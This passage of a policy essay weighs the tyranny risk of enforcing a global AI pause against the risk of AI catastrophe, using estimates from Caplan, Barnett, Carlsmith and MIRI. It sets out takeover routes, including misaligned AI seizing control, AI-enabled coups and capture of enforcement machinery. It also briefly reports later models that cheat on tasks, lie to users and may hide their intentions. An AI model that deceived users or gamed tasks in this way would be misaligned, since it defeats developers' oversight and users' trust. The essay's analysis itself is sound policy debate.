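A monopoly leaves fewer chances to stop a would-be dictator, though its owner could choose to preserve some of them. If the United States held the monopoly and kept a promise to leave other countries alone, of the kind *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses, its citizens would still have somewhere to flee. People under a world government would have nowhere to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* also argues that voters' ignorance would be an even bigger problem under a world government than in national democracies.

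### One world government, or two hundred countries

The economist Bryan Caplan makes the best-known case against world government in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He thinks totalitarian regimes have mostly failed because their later leaders stopped believing in them. Writing on Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao.

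A regime that wants loyal successors has to keep them from seeing that people elsewhere are richer and freer. But if it cuts itself off, it falls behind economically and militarily, and its neighbours may eventually overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma, because its officials would have no freer country to compare it with and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it.

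Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He raises the figure to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall. He admits that these figures are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he thinks the risk depends on political unity.

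Caplan attaches much less importance to surveillance. The later Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so he doubts that better cameras would have made it last longer. The real threat to such a regime is a secret sceptic inside the ruling party, whom a camera can't identify. He worries more about technology that could detect disloyal thoughts, make people docile or keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

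His argument therefore counts heavily against a singleton but much less against a pause. MIRI's draft agreement would leave the world's countries independent, which puts it closer to his 0.1% case than to his 25% case. He might still worry, because he expects countries to unify gradually. He says a world environmental agency with enough power to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. An AI agency that controlled chips, research and trade could grow in the same way. He also thinks a world of a few totalitarian states could be stable, as in Orwell's *1984*, because their people would see no better alternative abroad. This is a reason to worry about a pause controlled only by Washington and Beijing.

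Caplan's numbers give little support to the idea that a world government would quickly turn totalitarian. If one existed for the whole thousand years and the yearly risk were constant, his 25% would imply a risk of about 0.03% a year, or 1.4% over fifty years. A writer on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, who recommends Caplan's article, guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be "far less than 50%" even under a world government, but still considers the risk grave.

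Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. He also raised the possibility that a country with an AI breakthrough could subjugate the rest. Caplan replied in 2008 that a democratic world government could decay with no free country left outside it, and that nobody could keep such a breakthrough to themselves long enough to conquer the world. Much of the present argument is about whether he was right. If he was wrong about the breakthrough, countries that refuse to form a world government may have one imposed on them.

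### Could a pause last fifty years without a police state?

Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher Peter Barnett) thinks a long enough pause would probably lead to something close to a world government. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Even a short pause might grow into that. For example, after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

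He sees two reasons why governments would keep extending an AI pause. Nobody can prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions, so a government that demanded proof of safety might wait for decades. Hardware would also keep improving during the pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do, and a longer pause would lead to a bigger jump.

Meanwhile the temptation to cheat would grow. Governments have never eliminated tax havens, though most would like to, because a country gains by becoming one. A country that developed advanced AI alone might gain far more. The cost of developing it would also fall. Barnett uses an estimate of how much computing the human brain does to suggest that 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That much computing cost about $1 million when he wrote. He calculates that even a ban that raised hardware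 costs by 1,000% might lose its effect within a decade.

He concludes that keeping up a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he admits this depends on how well countries can cooperate. He expects the damage to outlast the pause. Decades after reunification, Germans in the former communist east still vote differently from those in the west. That is good evidence of lasting harm, but the East German police state also ended, and its former citizens now vote in free elections.

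Matthew Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was much too weak, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. Scher and colleagues cite later models that cheat on their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. These cases make GPT-4's apparent good behaviour less reassuring, though they don't show that a catastrophe is imminent.

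Another opponent of a pause estimates a 30% to 40% chance of tyranny if governments really enforced a global pause, and a 1% to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend. The same critic thinks a global pause would probably fail. That doesn't change how the tyranny risk compares with the benefit, because if a pause has only a one in ten chance of working, it brings a tenth of each. A failed attempt would do a different kind of harm, such as driving research to countries with laxer rules.

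The tyranny estimate assumes that the pause works, so governments have already built the enforcement machinery. Somebody would still have to capture it, close off opposition and make the result last. If each of these steps is equally likely once the one before has happened, each needs a probability of about 70% for the combined probability to reach 35%. That seems far too high for a few years of chip inspections. It's more believable for a worldwide secret police, and the critic expects that a pause would need some form of global government because an ordinary treaty wouldn't hold.

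### What arms control can and can't show

Supporters of a pause can point to treaties that have restricted dangerous technology for decades without producing a tyranny. The role of nuclear and chemical inspectors has largely stayed limited to inspection. Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis, has called for "an AI equivalent to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

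However, some treaties that leave people free also fail to stop cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention has no effective verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. AI is also far more useful than nerve gas, so a government would give up much more by complying. Arms control shows that limited inspections can stay limited, but it can't show that they would be enough for AI.

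How much force a treaty needs also depends on what its members want. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in a 2026 essay that an AI race may be easier to stop than people think. He imagines two countries that each put the chance of extinction at 50% if they build superintelligence first, 60% if their rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, a country has reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, winning may not be worth the 40 percentage points that racing adds to the risk.

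Each country in this example would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Inspectors can provide that reassurance, so the treaty would rarely have to rely on force. A government that thought the danger was imaginary would still want to race, so this works only if both governments believe something like Carlsmith's numbers.

### Who controls AI if nobody stops it?

Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse parts of their plan, such as centralizing AI hardware, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers, but argue that the present course is far more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys the company, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight.

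They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They would limit any new powers through shared international control, narrow legal authority and transparency. Such safeguards have a mixed record, as the surveillance of foreigners under Section 702 showed, so this part of their reply reduces the concern but does not remove it.

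Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains how a few people could end up with so much power without planning to take it. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide which written principles it will follow. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board final authority over what the principles mean and when to change them. The board would then control the AGI and the later systems the project built. If those systems improved fast enough, the board could become a de facto world government without needing inspectors, a treaty or a ban.

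The "one to ten people" figure is a guess, and it applies only if somebody can control a superintelligence, which MIRI doubts. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 90% has at most 10% left for tyranny, and so can't also expect tyranny to be the usual result of continuing AI development. MIRI's reply poses more of a problem for optimists. Somebody who thinks misaligned AI has only a 1% or 2% chance of causing a catastrophe is nearly certain that developers will control what they build, and so has the most reason to care who those developers are.

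Several companies building similar systems at about the same time might keep one another in check if none of them got far ahead. But if AI systems rapidly improved their successors, a lead of a few months could become very large.

### When restraint itself concentrates power

Carlsmith wants governments to be able to restrain AI, but his main fear is that trying to do so would concentrate power. He is less worried about regulation within one country. An AI regulator could approve a company's next model without owning it, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. The company would show the regulator its secrets, and the regulator would keep them from competitors.

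Rival countries have no neutral regulator. If the United States had to show international inspectors how its next model worked, it would expect the details to reach Chinese laboratories, including any secret ones. The two governments could avoid this by sharing everything, perhaps in a single project, or one side could become strong enough to decide for both. Either way, fewer people would control advanced AI. The governments could also refuse to approve any new models, but the ban would have to last until they found a safe way to end it.

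MIRI's draft would begin with such a ban. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it, including years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. A successful pause might therefore end in a joint monopoly, with the inspectors and chip registers still in place to enforce it.

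Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to rule out secret research everywhere "extremely scary" and much scarier than monitoring chips. He thinks a large coalition could use chip controls to prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. He also expects the first few years to be the most valuable for safety research. If he is right, a short pause would provide much of the benefit before the enforcers needed their most dangerous powers.

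He doesn't assume that a pause would make tyranny less likely. Governments could use the time to strengthen checks and balances, but power could also become more concentrated. Restraint might also let authoritarian countries catch up with democracies, and one of them might then gain permanent military and economic dominance. In that case, the lock-in would result from enforcing the pause too weakly on authoritarian countries.

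### The missing number

Suppose that permanent tyranny and an AI catastrophe would be equally bad. Enforcement is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than it raises the risk of tyranny:

C₀ − C₁ > T₁ − T₀

C is the chance of catastrophe and T is the chance of tyranny, with subscript 0 for a world without enforcement and 1 for a world with it. The critic who opposed a pause estimated T₁ and C₀, but the decision also depends on T₀, the chance of tyranny without enforcement.

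If the chance of tyranny under enforcement is 35% and enforcement lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, enforcement is worthwhile only if the chance of tyranny without it would be above 33%. If it lowers the risk by 10 points, the threshold is 25%. The table gives the threshold for other cases.

| Fall in catastrophe risk | 35% tyranny risk under enforcement | 10% tyranny risk under enforcement | 2% tyranny risk under enforcement |
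|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Above 33% | Above 8% | Above 0% |
| 10 points | Above 25% | Above 0% | Always pays |
| 30 points | Above 5% | Always pays | Always pays |

Estimates of the risk of tyranny without enforcement differ greatly. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts it below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Caplan's overall estimate is 5%, but that covers a thousand years and includes futures with a world government. Scher and colleagues give no number, though they clearly think the risk is far higher on the present course than under their proposed agreement.

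If the risk of tyranny without a pause is 1%, the critic is right to reject the pause, because it would add 34 points to that risk and remove at most 2 points of catastrophe risk. If the risk is 40%, the pause would be worthwhile even if it did nothing about misaligned AI. Two people could agree on everything about the pause and still disagree about whether to have one, because they expect different things from the companies and governments that would otherwise build superintelligence.

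This missing number matters less at the extremes. Someone who thinks enforcement would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40 percentage points should accept a 35% risk of tyranny, whatever would have happened without enforcement. A very small benefit would justify a light treaty for someone who thinks it brings only a 1% risk of tyranny.

Tyranny and catastrophe may not be equally bad, either. If tyranny were half as bad as a catastrophe, a 10-point fall in catastrophe risk would justify 20 extra points of tyranny risk, and the threshold would drop from 25% to 15%. If tyranny were twice as bad, the threshold would rise to 30%. One reason to consider tyranny less bad is that people may survive under it and might one day overthrow it. But Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

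### How many years?

A single figure for "tyranny under a pause" also leaves out how long the pause lasts. If a tyrant has a 1% chance of capturing the machinery each year, the total chance is about 5% over 5 years, 26% over 30 years and 39% over 50 years. A total risk of 35% would require a yearly chance of only about 0.9% over 50 years, but more than 8% over 5 years. The critic's 35% estimate may therefore be reasonable for a pause of several decades, but it would be very pessimistic for a short one.

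These figures are based on capture always leading to permanent tyranny. If only one capture in four did, a 1% yearly risk of capture would mean a lock-in risk of about 12% over fifty years.

Even during a perfectly run pause, people die of things that a safe superintelligence might prevent, and civilization remains exposed to other dangers. Carlsmith puts an individual's yearly risk of death at 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1%. He calculates that the minimum reduction in risk from misaligned AI that would justify another year of an ideal pause is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, and near the lower end for someone who cares mainly about civilization's survival. A 1% yearly risk of permanent tyranny would raise that person's minimum from about 0.1 points to about 1.1.

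The best length for a pause then depends on how quickly safety research progresses. In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, to 18%, then 16.2%. The yearly risk of permanent tyranny is 1%, and the pause has no other downsides. The chance of avoiding both disasters is 80% with no pause and peaks at about 84% with an eight-year pause. It falls to just below 80% with a twenty-year pause and about 60% with a fifty-year pause.

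If the yearly risk of tyranny were 0.1%, the best pause would last 29 years, and the chance of avoiding both disasters would be about 96%. Better safeguards would therefore make each year of a pause safer and justify a longer one.

The yearly risk would probably rise or fall with the amount of surveillance the pause needed. Starting late could make it higher from the beginning because, as Peter Barnett argues, governments that wait may lose their easier ways of restraining AI. That is a reason to prepare early, but a tyrant would also have more years to capture machinery built early, such as the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher propose.

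### Other ways to get stuck

Humanity could also get stuck with a bad order without anybody enforcing an AI endgame first.

| Route | Who or what ends up in control | Does it need enforcement machinery first? | What would a working pause do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured enforcement | A tyrant or an agency | Yes | Create the danger |
| AI-enabled coup | A small group | No, though it would help | Withhold the most useful AI, but give plotters an agency to seize |
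| Victory in an AI race | The winning company or state | No | Prevent it |
| Misaligned AI | An AI, if anyone survives | No | Prevent it |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Nobody in particular | No | Slow it down |

Lock-in could also happen gradually, without anyone intending it. A company that lets AI make its decisions might outcompete one that waits for a human manager, and a government might face similar pressure from its rivals. If this continued long enough, people might still hold elections and own shares but have little effect on what happened. A pause on new systems would slow this down, but people could keep handing decisions to the systems they already had.

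No one has reliable probabilities for these routes, and the routes overlap. If officials in an AI inspectorate used its files and chips to seize power, that would be both a coup and a case of captured enforcement. The winner of a race would probably build surveillance afterwards to protect its position. Most scenarios of permanent tyranny would therefore include some enforcement machinery, but in many of them it would be built after someone had already won.

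The claim that permanent tyrants usually need enforcement machinery is therefore easier to defend than the claim that the machinery usually creates them. Neither claim covers every lock-in, because extinction would be permanent without any police, and a society whose members were all created loyal would need very few.

Captured enforcement could also become the most likely route to lock-in because a pause had made the other routes less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a pause there is a 15% chance of permanent rule by the winner of a race, a 10% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI and a 5% chance of a coup, for a total of 30%. Suppose a pause cuts those three to a combined 4% but adds an 8% chance of captured enforcement. The total would fall to 12%, with captured enforcement making up two-thirds of it. Opposing the pause because enforcement had become the main route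 to lock-in could therefore be a mistake.

The argument that enforcement machinery is the main route to lock-in is strong for a singleton with a central enforcer. Whoever captured that enforcer would control the world, nobody outside could help, and AGI could make the result last. The argument is much weaker for a treaty that enforces a few bans through AI systems in many countries, as long as no single government can change what those systems obey. Such a treaty might still be permanent, but most of human life would remain open to change.

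A monopoly is at least as dangerous, but only partly because of its enforcement machinery. The owner would have the spies, the weapons and the best AI, and could use each to protect the others. But if the AI were powerful enough, it could build whatever surveillance it needed after the owner had won. Restricting the owner's inspectors and spies would therefore do little good without also restricting who could command the AI.

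The case against a pause depends much more on how the pause is designed. It is weak for a few years of chip controls that both the United States and China want, because both countries keep their own governments and armies, and neither gets AGI. It becomes stronger if enforcers have to police research, read what people ask their chatbots or search homes, and stronger still if they do so for fifty years. Matthew Barnett's description of a police state would then be fair.
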